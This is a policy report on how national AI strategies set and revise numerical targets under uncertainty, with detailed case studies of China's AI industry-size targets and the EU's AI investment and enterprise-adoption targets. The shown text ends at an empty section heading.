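# National AI Strategies: How They Handle Uncertainty and Whether Their Targets Held

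## What national AI strategies are and how their targets can be judged

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals and measures for artificial intelligence (AI) across a whole country. Governments use these strategies to announce how they will fund research, train people, write rules and get firms to use AI. Many include numerical targets with deadlines, such as the number of people trained or the share of firms using AI by a given year. Their titles vary ("action plan", "strategic program", "policy framework"), so counting them requires a rule. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, count any document that is strictly about AI and covers an entire country. This excludes general digital strategies with a chapter on AI, as well as plans for one industry or for the civil service alone. This report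 also covers the European Union's joint plan, which is not national but works in much the same way.

Most accounts treat Canada's 2017 strategy as the first. China and Finland followed the same year. By Faveri and Bhasin's count, 49 countries had a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 in preparation. The early strategies came mostly from technologically advanced states, but emerging economies adopted more than half of the new strategies of 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Other counts are lower, because lists go out of date and their compilers define strategies differently. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) puts the total by 2025 at just over 60 countries.

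OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so nearly all of the 68 governments counted for that year had written their first strategy before it came out.

### What the documents contain

A strategy usually opens by assessing the country's strengths and gaps. It then sets out actions under fairly standard headings. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025) lists these as research, education and the workforce, digital infrastructure, ethics and regulation, uses in particular sectors, inclusion, security, and international collaboration. The planning period is typically five years or more.

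Faveri and Bhasin coded the contents of 74 of the strategies available in English. Support for national research appears in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68. Building national capacity is a goal in 61. Human rights are a goal in only 23, and fewer than 30 strategies concentrate on legislation and regulation. Becoming an "AI leader" is a goal in 59, but they cannot all achieve it unless "leader" means something modest, such as leading a region or a niche.

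*National Strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (Jorge Ricart, Van Roy and colleagues, 2022) reviewed European strategies written just before ChatGPT and found that every one covered open data, skills and support for start-ups. All the governments also agreed that they should evaluate their progress, but few had set out how they would do it.

A published strategy is therefore evidence only of intent, and Stanford HAI gives the same warning about its map of countries that have one. Learning whether anything happened requires checking the targets.

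### Four kinds of target

Most of the numbers in these documents are point targets, which give a single figure for a stated date, with no range or alternative. These targets count different things.

| Kind of target | What it counts | Invented example | Who or what decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What the government puts in, such as money, professorships or chips | Spend €500 million on AI research by 2026 | Mostly the government itself |
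| Output | What a programme directly produces | Train 10,000 AI specialists by 2026 | The programme, its teachers and its applicants |
| Outcome | A change in the economy or society | Half of all firms use AI by 2030 | Firms, prices and foreign technology as well as policy |
| Rank | The country's place in an international league table | Reach the top ten of an AI index by 2026 | Other countries and the table's method |

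The vocabulary comes from the evaluation of development aid. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that collects policy data, defined an outcome in its 2002 glossary of evaluation terms as the "likely or achieved short-term and medium-term effects of an intervention's outputs". The second edition, *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), notes that governments now apply the same concepts to domestic policy, but usage varies. *Benchmarking National AI Strategies*, an early policy brief from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, has only two categories, input and output, and counts everything that shows whether a goal was reached as output. That puts the number of people who finish a course in the same category as the number of firms that change how they work,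 although either can change without the other.

Governments spend money on courses, which train people, who may or may not change what firms do. The government has less control at each step. Outcomes nearly always have what the World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* calls an "alternative explanation", a plausible cause other than the programme. For example, if firms adopt AI because an American company has released a cheap chatbot, a ministry can meet its adoption target without having done anything useful. Whether a target was met therefore does not show whether the policy worked.

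Rank targets have an extra weakness, because the people who compile a ranking can move a country even when nothing in that country has changed. The 2024 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, used 40 indicators in three groups, according to the Tashkent Times. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) changed the focus of the index from how ready a government was to use AI in public services to how far it could harness AI to benefit the public, and they used 69 indicators in six groups. China rose from 23rd to 8th. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to a growing body of evidence about China, and they think the country's true position is higher still.

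China's 8th place comes from a corrected or revised version of the index, released in January 2026. When the edition first came out in December 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reported China in sixth. A government with the same rankings that had promised "the top seven by 2025" would have met its target in December but missed it after the January revision.

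### What it takes to judge one

Judging a target takes five things.

- A definition of what is being counted.
- A baseline, meaning the level at the start.
- A date by which the change should have happened.
- A source of data that will still exist on that date.
- Someone with the job of reporting the result.

Definitions cause the most trouble in judging targets. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung gives the example of a plan to create more AI professorships, where counting them requires deciding when a professor's work is AI and when it is statistics or robotics. Money is not much easier to count. OECD's *Set enabling conditions for AI development and uptake in the European Union* reports that when the OECD asked EU governments about their AI budgets, most of the figures they gave were commitments rather than actual spending, and some included EU or private money. Whether a government has kept a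 promise to invest €1 billion can therefore depend on which money is counted.

Judging whether a country met a target for change, such as "double the number of start-ups", requires a baseline. If the target is a level, such as "half of all firms", one can tell without a baseline whether the country reached it, but not whether reaching it was hard.

Pelissari and colleagues stress that an indicator's data must be easy to collect and to update through an existing process. For Brazil's strategy, they compared a list of 56 candidate indicators with other countries' strategies and ended with 30 they considered feasible. A subtler problem arises when officials track only whether they have carried out their own actions. Austria's monitoring covers 65 measures, and the OECD records 55 of them as complete. That count is useful, but it doesn't show whether anything outside the ministries has changed.

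A target whose date has passed gets one of these verdicts:

- Met.
- Overshot: the country passed the figure by a wide margin, or years early.
- Missed.
- Replaced before its date: the government dropped or rewrote the target while it was still running.
- Not measurable: at least one of the five requirements is lacking, and nothing else fills the gap.

Targets that are not yet due are labelled on course or off course. An "overshot" target is good news for a government, but a target passed five years early was a poor forecast, and planners who relied on it may have built too little of what the faster growth required.

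The verdict can hang on choices that look like technicalities. Take an invented country whose government promised in 2020 to double the share of firms using AI by 2025. The latest survey available to the drafters, from 2019, put the share at 8%. The survey for 2020, published after the strategy, put it at 10%. So "double" means either 16% or 20%. In 2025 the statistics office finds that 18% of firms run an AI system as part of their operations. If it also counts firms where staff merely use a chatbot for letters and summaries, the figure is 44%. (The wider definition makes no difference to the baselines, since hardly anyone had such a chatbot in 2020.)

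| Definition of "using AI" | Result in 2025 | Against the 2019 baseline (target 16%) | Against the 2020 baseline (target 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system in the firm's operations | 18% | Met | Missed |
| Any use, including staff chatbots | 44% | Overshot | Overshot |

The same promise and the same set of firms can produce three different verdicts without anyone falsifying the data. If the strategy gave neither a baseline nor a definition, the correct verdict is a fourth, "not measurable", even though the minister may want to cite the 44%. A fair assessment judges a government by the definition it had in mind when it made the promise, as far as that can be established from the documents, and notes when a later definition would change the verdict.

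### Risk and deep uncertainty

Some of what can go wrong with a plan is ordinary risk, where planners do not know what will happen but have a sound basis for estimating the odds. Suppose a ministry wants 1,000 graduates from an AI course, and one in five students on similar courses has dropped out. It should admit 1,250 students, and perhaps a hundred more in case more drop out than usual.

Planners face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the full range of possible outcomes. In 2019 nobody had a reliable figure for the chance that the skills taught on the course would matter much less by the time the students graduated. Experts would have given very different odds, and many would not have considered the possibility. Adding a hundred places can make up for students dropping out, but not for their skills losing value. Without agreed odds, planners cannot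 work out an average, so it is more sensible to look for a plan that does tolerably in many futures, or that the government can change cheaply, than for the best plan for the expected future.

Large language models (LLMs) upset earlier plans for AI in three ways. An LLM is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text that can write, answer questions and program. It is the best-known type of generative AI, which also includes models that produce images and sound. First, before November 2022 a planner could reasonably picture AI as a collection of separate systems, such as one to read medical scans and another to spot fraud, each built by specialists from its own data. ChatGPT made it widely known that one general model could serve many uses. Second, training and running LLMs takes enormous computing capacity ("compute", often counted in specialised chips called GPUs), which became scarce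 as demand surged. Faveri and Bhasin observe that second-generation strategies give more weight to access to compute. Third, a firm or a person could now start using AI by typing, without employing a specialist. By 2025, 36.8% of individuals in OECD countries had used generative AI tools, and more than three-quarters of students had, according to OECD data published by ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. Those figures count people and not firms, but a strategy that assumed adoption would wait for trained engineers was wrong about which would come first.

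### Four ways to allow for surprise

The mildest remedy is a range. Instead of 20% of firms by 2025, the invented government could have promised between 15% and 25%. A range reflects ordinary risk and takes no extra effort, but it handles deep uncertainty badly because its width is based on how much such numbers have varied before. In the example, the 18% falls inside the range, but the 44% is far above it.

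A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test a plan rather than to predict. They write several scenarios and check how each measure would perform in all of them. A programme to train machine-learning engineers might do well in a future where firms build their own systems but waste money in one where they rent a general model from abroad. The ministry can then shrink the programme, or redesign it so that it has some value in both. Scenarios can cover more than ranges can because they can include a change in kind. They are still limited to what planners can imagine, and they easily end up as an appendix that no budget refers to. One explanation, which Azin and Zandhessami cite from earlier research, is that foresight work looks decades ahead while policy runs on short cycles. Their own sample of "15-20" strategies is too vague to rely on.

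When planners can name a particular event, they can prepare a contingency plan, which is an action made ready in advance in case that event happens. For example, a government that depends on imported chips might sign a standby contract for computing capacity in a friendly country, to take effect if its supplier restricts exports. The contract would be very useful if that happened, but it would not help with an event that nobody had specified, and keeping it ready costs money even in years when it is not needed.

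Scheduled reviews require less foresight. The government decides in advance when it will reopen the strategy, and may also specify signposts in advance, which are observable developments that prompt a review or a change of plan. For example, a ministry might commit to reconsidering its training budget within three months if the price of using a leading AI model falls by 90% within a year. Nobody has to foresee why the price would fall. A strategy that sets out when and how it will be revised is called an adaptive strategy. Revision alone does not make a strategy adaptive, because a government can revise in a hurry without having planned to. Around half of EU governments told the OECD that generative AI had influenced their recent updates, but that doesn't show the updates were planned for. One revision is not enough either. In early 2025, when many governments had just put compute at the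 centre of their plans, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model whose impact came from careful redesign rather than "brute compute", as the chief executive of Oxford Insights wrote in a note in Iida and colleagues' report.

A government that rewrites its targets whenever the world changes can never be shown to have missed one, a drawback that advocates of adaptability tend to overlook. This is why "replaced before its date" has to be a separate verdict from success and failure, and why it matters whether the old number stays on the record next to the new one.

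### How the cases were chosen

This report compares the AI strategies of China, France, Japan, Germany, South Korea, India, Turkey, Canada, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. They were chosen for their public documents, dated goals and at least some data on what happened afterwards, and for variety in how governments plan. Variety sometimes overrode the other criteria. Canada, Singapore and the United States set few outcome targets, but they are included because funding programmes while avoiding forecasts is also a way of handling uncertainty.

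Picking countries that have dated goals and usable data biases the sample. Pelissari and colleagues note that most strategies are aspirational and do not specify how they will be tracked, so the chosen countries are better documented than the other eighty or so. The sample can be used to compare kinds of target and styles of planning, but not to estimate the share of targets met worldwide.

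## China: industry-size targets passed years early

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan runs to 2030 in three steps, each with a target for the size of the industry and a target for China's standing in the world. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) gives the targets as follows.

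| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | World standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | Technology in step with advanced levels abroad, industry in the "first echelon internationally" |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | "The world's primary AI innovation center" |

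The industry figures are outcome targets, all set as minimums. Growing from 150 billion to 1 trillion yuan in ten years requires an increase of about 21% a year, and the drafters kept the pace almost constant, at 22% a year up to 2025 and 20% after that. They gave no range or alternative path.

They gave no baseline either. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cited an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017 from the market researcher iiMedia Research. On that estimate, the industry had to grow tenfold in three years to reach the first target.

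### What happened

In March 2026 Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, said the core AI industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan (about US$174 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and a fifth above the 2030 target. The ministry expects more than 750 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, according to Shen's *工信部：今年上半年我国AI核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (2026).

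It is less clear whether the industry met its first target, for 2020, because the counts differ. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under Li's ministry, put the AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1%, Xinhua reported in January 2021. That is twice the target, and the growth rate implies about 263 billion for 2019, so by this count the industry had passed the target before 2020 began. But in September 2020 a vice-minister put the core industry at only 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). By that count, the industry would have had to triple within a year to reach the target. iiMedia Research's *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告* (2020) gives the same 51 billion, so the ministry and iiMedia probably used the same count, though it is unclear who made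 it.

*Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) reports that the industry grew 13.9% to 578.4 billion yuan in 2023, which implies about 508 billion in 2022. The industry had therefore passed the second target, set for 2025, at least three years early.

There is no comparable result for the related-industry targets of 1 trillion and 5 trillion yuan, because the minister's figure and CAICT's estimates cover the core industry or the AI industry as a whole.

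World standing in AI has no agreed measure. In *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (January 2026), a research group at the China Center for Information Industry Development placed China's overall strength in the global first tier, almost the wording of the 2020 goal. The center is another institute under the industry ministry, so this is close to self-assessment. Test results are better evidence. The Bank of China's research institute (2025) cites Stanford HAI's finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on major benchmarks shrank from 17.5% in 2023 to 0.3% in 2024. The best models were near the maximum score on some of those tests, which makes them look more alike than they were. Still, the 2025 goal of "some technologies at a world-leading level" seems a fair description of what China achieved. Nobody has specified how to judge whether China has met the 2030 goal of being the world's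 primary centre.

### What counts as the core industry

Official bodies disagree about the industry's size even for the same year. For 2024, CAICT put it at about 908 billion yuan. Global Times' *What does China's $96b AI industry mean for the world?* (2025) reports a CCID figure of just over 700 billion, and People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025) reports the same from CNNIC, the state internet information centre.

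At its annual conference in December 2025, the ministry put that year's total at more than 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). Eleven days earlier, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) reported CAICT's forecast of more than 1.2 trillion. Both can be true, because a total above 1.2 trillion is also above 1 trillion.

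The table puts the figures side by side, in billions of yuan. "Implied" marks those worked out from a published growth rate.

| Year | Target | CAICT | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | About 263 (implied) | 51 (vice-minister) |
| 2020 | 150 | 303 | – |
| 2022 | – | – | About 508 (implied) |
| 2023 | – | About 730 (implied) | 578 |
| 2024 | – | 908 | Over 700 (CCID, CNNIC) |
| 2025 | 400 | About 1,270 (implied) | Over 1,000 (ministry, December 2025), over 1,200 (minister, March 2026) |

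CCID, an institute under the same ministry, has since valued "core industries powered by artificial intelligence" at 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025, as Ma (2026) reports in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*. That is four times the minister's figure, so the two must measure different things.

The State Council did not define the core industry when it set the targets, and various bodies have since divided up the AI industry differently. *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Zhu, Geng and He, 2026) describes several of these divisions. In 2018 a state standards institute separated core business from associated and derivative business. By 2021 the industry was usually divided into foundation, technology and application layers, and in 2024 the industry ministry moved to four layers, one of them for large models. Zhu, Geng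 and He still see an "urgent need" for a system to measure the industry, and Geng works at the research institute of China's statistics bureau.

Their own catalogue for Zhejiang province shows how broadly "core" can be defined. They count every firm in certain lines of business, including chip making, computer manufacturing, internet search and digital content for games. To find firms outside those lines, they search business descriptions for 110 keywords, such as "blockchain" and "database", and government departments then confirm the matches. The national totals don't come from this catalogue, but people making the national estimates face the same choices.

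CAICT divides its own total for 2024 into 309.9 billion yuan for infrastructure, 31.5 billion for models and 566.5 billion for applications, according to TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025). AI-equipped phones, computers and connected cars drove the growth in applications. The total may therefore rise when a phone maker adds an AI assistant to an existing phone, even if it sells no more phones than before.

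TechNode describes these amounts as revenue, and adding up different companies' revenue counts some money more than once. Suppose a chip maker sells a chip for 100 yuan, a server maker sells the server containing it for 150, and a cloud company earns 200 by renting the server out. Together, the three firms have revenue of 450 yuan, although the final customers paid only 200.

CAICT's figures suggest but do not prove that its coverage of the industry changed between 2020 and 2023. Growing from 303 billion yuan in 2020 to the implied 730 billion in 2023 takes an average of 34% a year, but the published growth rates were only 15% for 2020 and 14% for 2023, the second from a different count. Either the industry grew much faster in 2021 and 2022, or CAICT was counting more in 2023 than in 2020. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reports that by August 2026,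 nine years after the State Council set the targets, CAICT had led the drafting of two industry standards, one to define the AI sector and one to identify AI companies.

The 2025 target was too low as a forecast, whichever count is used. Even the lower count for 2024, 700 billion yuan, was 75% above the target a year early, so officials did not need to stretch the definition to meet it. The claim that the industry passed the 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan five years early does depend on the wider count. If the industry was worth 700 billion yuan in 2024 and grew by the 40% that CAICT reports for 2025, it reached 980 billion, just short of the target.

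### How much was due to large language models

By the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was a month old, the industry had already passed the 2025 target. LLMs cannot explain that.

They contributed more to passing the 2030 target, but perhaps less than one would expect. CAICT reports that the industry grew 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. If it had instead grown 15% a year from 2023, the rate CAICT reported for 2020, it would have reached about 965 billion yuan in 2025 and passed one trillion yuan in 2026. On this rough calculation, the boom brought the date forward by only a year.

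Most of the error was already present in 2020, when CAICT's figure was twice the target for that year. By 2025 its figure was a little over three times the target. The ratio rose by a factor of about 1.6 because growth exceeded the planned rate, though wider coverage may explain some of the increase. The drafters mainly misjudged how large the industry was, or were using a narrower definition of it.

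The segment selling models and the software frameworks for building them made up only 7% of CAICT's total in 2025, even after nearly tripling that year. About half of the total's growth that year came from infrastructure, which includes computing capacity, and a third came from applications. LLMs add to the total mostly through what firms spend on the machines that run them.

Private forecasters did no better than the State Council. In early 2021 the research firm iResearch projected an AI industry of more than 450 billion yuan by 2025, and a year earlier iiMedia Research had expected the core industry to pass 1 trillion by 2030. Both numbers are suspiciously close to the official targets. If the forecasters used those targets as an anchor, their projections can't serve as a check on them.

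It is also doubtful how much of the growth the plan caused. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, note that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. In 2020 China's AI industry grew by 15% and the world's by 12%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry scale exceeds US$40bil in 2020* (2021). The plan may have contributed to that three-point lead, but most of China's growth that year seems to have come from forces at work worldwide.

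### Local targets and duplicated investment

Local governments also set their own targets. Beijing's three-year plan to become an AI hub called for core AI industry output of 300 billion yuan. The city expected to reach that in 2024, a year early, according to the municipal government's *Core Output Value of Beijing's AI Industry to Surpass CNY 300 Billion* (2024). It now aims for an AI industry of more than 550 billion yuan in 2026, according to its *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026).

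Beijing's AI industry reached nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024. The municipal government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) puts this at half of the national total, which implies a total of about 700 billion. Using CAICT's national figure of 908 billion, Beijing's share is 39%. CAICT estimates that Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong together hold more than 80% of the industry, so if other provinces have similar ambitions, most are starting from very little.

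It is hard to establish whether local targets led regions to pay for the same things twice. Profits are a better clue than revenue, because a server in an empty data centre adds as much to total revenue as one in constant use. In the one region that Zhu and colleagues measured, revenue rose by 11.6% in 2024 while profits fell by 2.1%, and computing-power firms made a loss overall. The researchers attribute the weak profits to factors such as heavy earlier spending on research, but overcapacity would look much the same in the accounts. One unnamed region is also too little evidence for a conclusion about the whole country.

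CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) also reports that far fewer companies now actively develop foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. This would be consistent with too many firms having started on similar models, but the number of firms in a young industry often falls even when local officials play no part.

### What the drafters foresaw

The 2017 plan has a paragraph on the uncertainties of AI, which covers how AI might affect society, such as by changing employment, invading privacy and straining international relations. The plan does not discuss the uncertainty of its own numerical targets.

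They did ask for annual and mid-term evaluations, and for "dynamic adjustment" of plans in the light of progress and "new trends in technological development". They therefore intended to adapt, but set no signposts and no rule for deciding when a target should change. By CAICT's count, the industry had reached twice the first target by 2020, which was an obvious occasion to revisit the other two.

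The drafters also did not foresee that one general model, the LLM, would take over work they had assigned to separate branches of research. They listed natural language processing last among eight key technologies, though its goals included understanding and generating language across many subjects, which is part of what an LLM does.

In its action plan for 2018–2020, translated by Triolo and Kania (2018), the industry ministry described the expected future more concretely, with separate accuracy targets for different products: 96% for recognising Chinese speech, more than 85% for translating between Chinese and English, and more than 90% for identifying faces in complex moving scenes. The ministry also wanted new AI chips to support one or more mainstream types of neural network, and gave three examples. These did not include the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, which researchers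 at Google had published six months before the ministry finished its plan.

Two features of the 2017 plan nevertheless limited the damage. The plan spread research money over many approaches and called for support for exploratory work "where there is no consensus". It also set its industry-size targets in yuan, so revenue from LLMs could count towards them as easily as revenue from face recognition.

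### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. China's AI plan had already listed "high-end chips" among the things the country lacked, and it called for research to close the gap. But it also encouraged Chinese firms to buy companies abroad and invited foreign AI firms to open research centres in China. It included no contingency measures in case another government cut off the supply.

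The industry-size target was almost insensitive to the US chip export controls. When a Chinese data centre buys a domestic chip because it cannot get an American one, money that would have gone abroad becomes revenue for China's industry, even if the chip is slower or costs more. The infrastructure layer in CAICT's figures grew by 54% in 2024 and 59% in 2025, while the controls were in force. The controls matter far more to the goal of world leadership, which is not measured in yuan.

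How much the controls have held China back is disputed. Ma reports that Wang Yiming, a former deputy director of a State Council research centre, argues that American containment spurred new breakthroughs. CAICT makes a similar argument, citing DeepSeek's strong results with limited resources. It also found that some domestic chips now run DeepSeek's R1 model with about the same accuracy as DeepSeek reported on Nvidia's H800, a chip built for the Chinese market under the controls.

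That finding about accuracy is weak evidence of a chip's speed or cost, and no evidence that the chip can train a new model, because a model should give much the same answers on any chip that does the arithmetic properly. CAICT itself describes American companies as the ones moving from clusters of 100,000 chips towards a million. China has also been adding capacity. In January 2026 the industry ministry reported several new domestic AI chips and a national AI computing capacity of 1,590 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026).

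### From industry size to adoption

After the industry passed its size targets, officials set targets for how widely people and firms use AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, which Sun (2025) mentions in *2024年全球人工智能IT总投资规模超3000亿美元*. The initiative aims to build AI into all parts of the economy and society. The opinions call for adoption of "new-generation intelligent terminals", AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

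Eight government bodies followed with a manufacturing plan dated December 2025, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). This round of policy reflects the shock of the export controls. Caixin Global's *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan* (2026) lists a secure supply of core AI technology by 2027 among the government's aims.

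The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for carrying out AI Plus in full. In its March 2026 annual work report, the government promised large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors and very large new computing clusters.

Manufacturing at least has a baseline. Li put AI adoption at more than 30% of manufacturers with a turnover of 20 million yuan or more at the end of 2025, though it is unclear how much a factory has to do with AI to count. The 70% target is vaguer still, because it combines devices with software agents and the percentage could refer to people, firms or products. If it refers to devices, ordinary phone and computer upgrades could achieve much of it.

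## European Union: investment and business adoption targets

Unlike China's State Council, which set targets for the size of its AI industry, the European Union (EU) set targets for AI investment and, later, for how many firms should use AI. The investment targets come from the Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, drew up with the member states in 2018 and reviewed in 2021. EU lawmakers set the adoption target in a separate law in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out.

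The 2018 plan mainly aimed to get national governments to write AI strategies. By 2024, 23 of the 27 member states had one, which the European Commission counts as evidence that the plan worked. In the 2021 review, the Commission turned to carrying out those strategies, speeding up investment, and preventing member states' efforts from conflicting.

### Twenty billion euros, then twenty billion a year

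In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog, published an audit of how the Commission had carried out the plan.

| Whose money | 2018–2020 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Public and private investment across the EU | €20 billion in total | €20 billion a year over the next decade |
| AI funding from the EU budget | €1.5 billion in total | €1 billion a year, 2021–2027 |

The total for 2018–2020 averages just under €7 billion a year, so annual investment had to roughly triple afterwards. The Commission manages much of the EU budget, but most of this investment was beyond its control because national governments and private firms decide what they invest.

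The auditors found that nobody had settled how much each member state would contribute to the €20 billion, and that the Commission had no proper system for monitoring investment. They cite some estimates that the gap between American and EU investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. Without agreement on whose investment counts, the closest verdict on the €20 billion for 2018–2020 is "not measurable", though someone willing to trust an estimate could reach a firmer one.

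The EU-budget targets should be easier to judge because they cover spending through known programmes. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that the Commission nearly reached its €1.5 billion target for 2018–2020. The auditors found that it fell €600 million short of its €2 billion target for 2021–2022 because Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, started late.

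The Commission reports a much higher figure for the same two years, more than €3 billion. It counts money offered in calls for proposals under both Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, a programme for putting digital technology to use. It also now tags the use of AI in every part of Horizon Europe, so a medical project that uses AI to sort its scans might be included. The Commission beat its target by half on this count but missed it by 30% on the lower one.

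A third count matches neither of the others. In the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2024* (2024), a breakdown by the Commission's research centre assigns about €9.4 billion of EU money to the goal of AI adoption. Only €2.5 billion of that comes from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, over at least four years. The breakdown isn't meant to include all AI research, which may explain why that figure is lower than the €3 billion for two years. The EU's regional funds contribute exactly €1,584 million to each of AI, cloud computing and data analytics, so that part of the total is evidently a common sum divided by three.

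The auditors also found that AI projects under Horizon 2020, the previous research programme, led to an average of 0.65 patent applications per €10 million spent, against 0.87 for the programme as a whole. Software is often hard to patent, so this comparison may be slightly unfair to AI. One cybersecurity project for self-driving cars expanded its plan for exploiting the results from eight pages to 117, but nothing reached the market. The EU also funded three separate projects to classify types of AI, with no coordination between them.

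The audit of research funding stops at 2022, so LLMs can't explain these weaknesses. LLMs are more relevant to the auditors' complaint that the investment targets, unchanged since 2018, were "too vague and outdated".

### Who wanted new targets and who wanted indicators

The auditors' recommendations had eight parts. The Commission accepted four and refused four.

The European Commission agreed to reassess the investment targets by mid-2025 and conceded that the 2018 figure "can no longer serve as a benchmark" after investment in generative AI surged. It also agreed to monitor the plan regularly, to give small firms a single point of access to EU-funded AI facilities, and to do more to get research results into use.

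The European Commission refused to agree national investment targets with the member states. It argued that governments with their own targets might all invest in fashionable areas such as generative AI and neglect others, whereas pooled money can buy larger computers. The concern about duplication is reasonable, and China's provinces may have had the same problem, but when 27 governments share a single target, none of them can be blamed for missing it. A 2022 law already requires each member state to submit a roadmap with its own projected path towards the EU's digital targets.

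The Commission also turned down a special financing scheme for small AI companies, a system for tagging AI spending across the whole EU budget, and performance indicators specific to AI. Tagging would mean more paperwork for everyone who receives EU money. The Commission argued that the indicators "might not be relevant" because the technology changes so quickly. That is a good argument against counting, say, speech-recognition projects. But the share of funded projects that still have users three years later would be as relevant for LLMs as for whatever follows them.

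In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), the member states' governments took a position between those of the Commission and the auditors. They agreed that the 2018 targets were no longer a benchmark, asked for "well-founded, future-proof" ones and called for a revision of the 2021 plan. Like the Commission, they disliked prescriptive national targets. They agreed with the auditors in principle on indicators, but insisted on adding no burdens for governments, funding bodies or recipients, and asked the Commission to review its existing indicators before deciding whether AI needed its own.

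The target of €20 billion a year fits best under "replaced before its date", although imperfectly, because in 2024 the Commission and the governments dropped the old number without having a new one. Being "future-proof" is also not an obvious requirement for an investment target, since a sum in euros set years in advance will become outdated if costs or ambitions change. A rule for revising the target would have addressed that more directly than a better number.

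### What the 75% target counts

The adoption target belongs to the Digital Decade Policy Programme, a set of digital goals for 2030. Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2022/2481* (2022) calls for at least 75% of EU enterprises to have taken up "one or more" of cloud computing services, big data and artificial intelligence. A firm that uses cloud-based accounting software but no AI can therefore count towards the target. The auditors, among others, describe the target more narrowly, as 75% of firms using AI.

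In practice the Commission applies a stricter test. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1353* (2023) has a separate indicator for each technology, and the Commission compares each indicator with 75%. All three come from an annual survey of enterprises by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The AI indicator is the share of enterprises using at least one AI technology from a list that included text mining, speech recognition, image recognition, machine learning and natural language generation. Language generation was on the list by 2021, so firms that adopted LLMs could be counted without a change of definition.

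The difference between the two readings is large. The European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026) puts cloud computing at 46.7% of enterprises, data analytics at 39.9% and AI at nearly 20%. The share using at least one of them can't be lower than 46.7%, which is where it would be if every user of analytics or AI also used the cloud. If firms adopted the three independently of each other, it would be about 74%:

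1 − (0.533 × 0.601 × 0.80) ≈ 0.74

Firms that use one of these technologies are more likely to use the others, so the true figure is probably below 74%. Even so, the EU could meet the legislated target by 2030 with AI use far below 75%.

A change in the data indicator also makes the target easier to meet. Until 2023 a firm had to analyse "big data" to count, and 14% did so in 2020. Since the 2024 report, any data analytics has counted.

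The choice of survey matters at least as much as the choice of indicator. Reuters' *Over a third of EU firms adopt AI* (2024) covered a report commissioned by Amazon Web Services, which found that more than a third of European businesses had adopted AI in 2023. Eurostat's figure for the same year was 8%. Amazon sells cloud and AI services and has an interest in a high number, but a looser definition of adoption could explain much of the gap without any bias. Eurostat's survey covers only enterprises with ten or more employees, so neither figure describes every business in the EU.

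### A projection that lasted a year and a half

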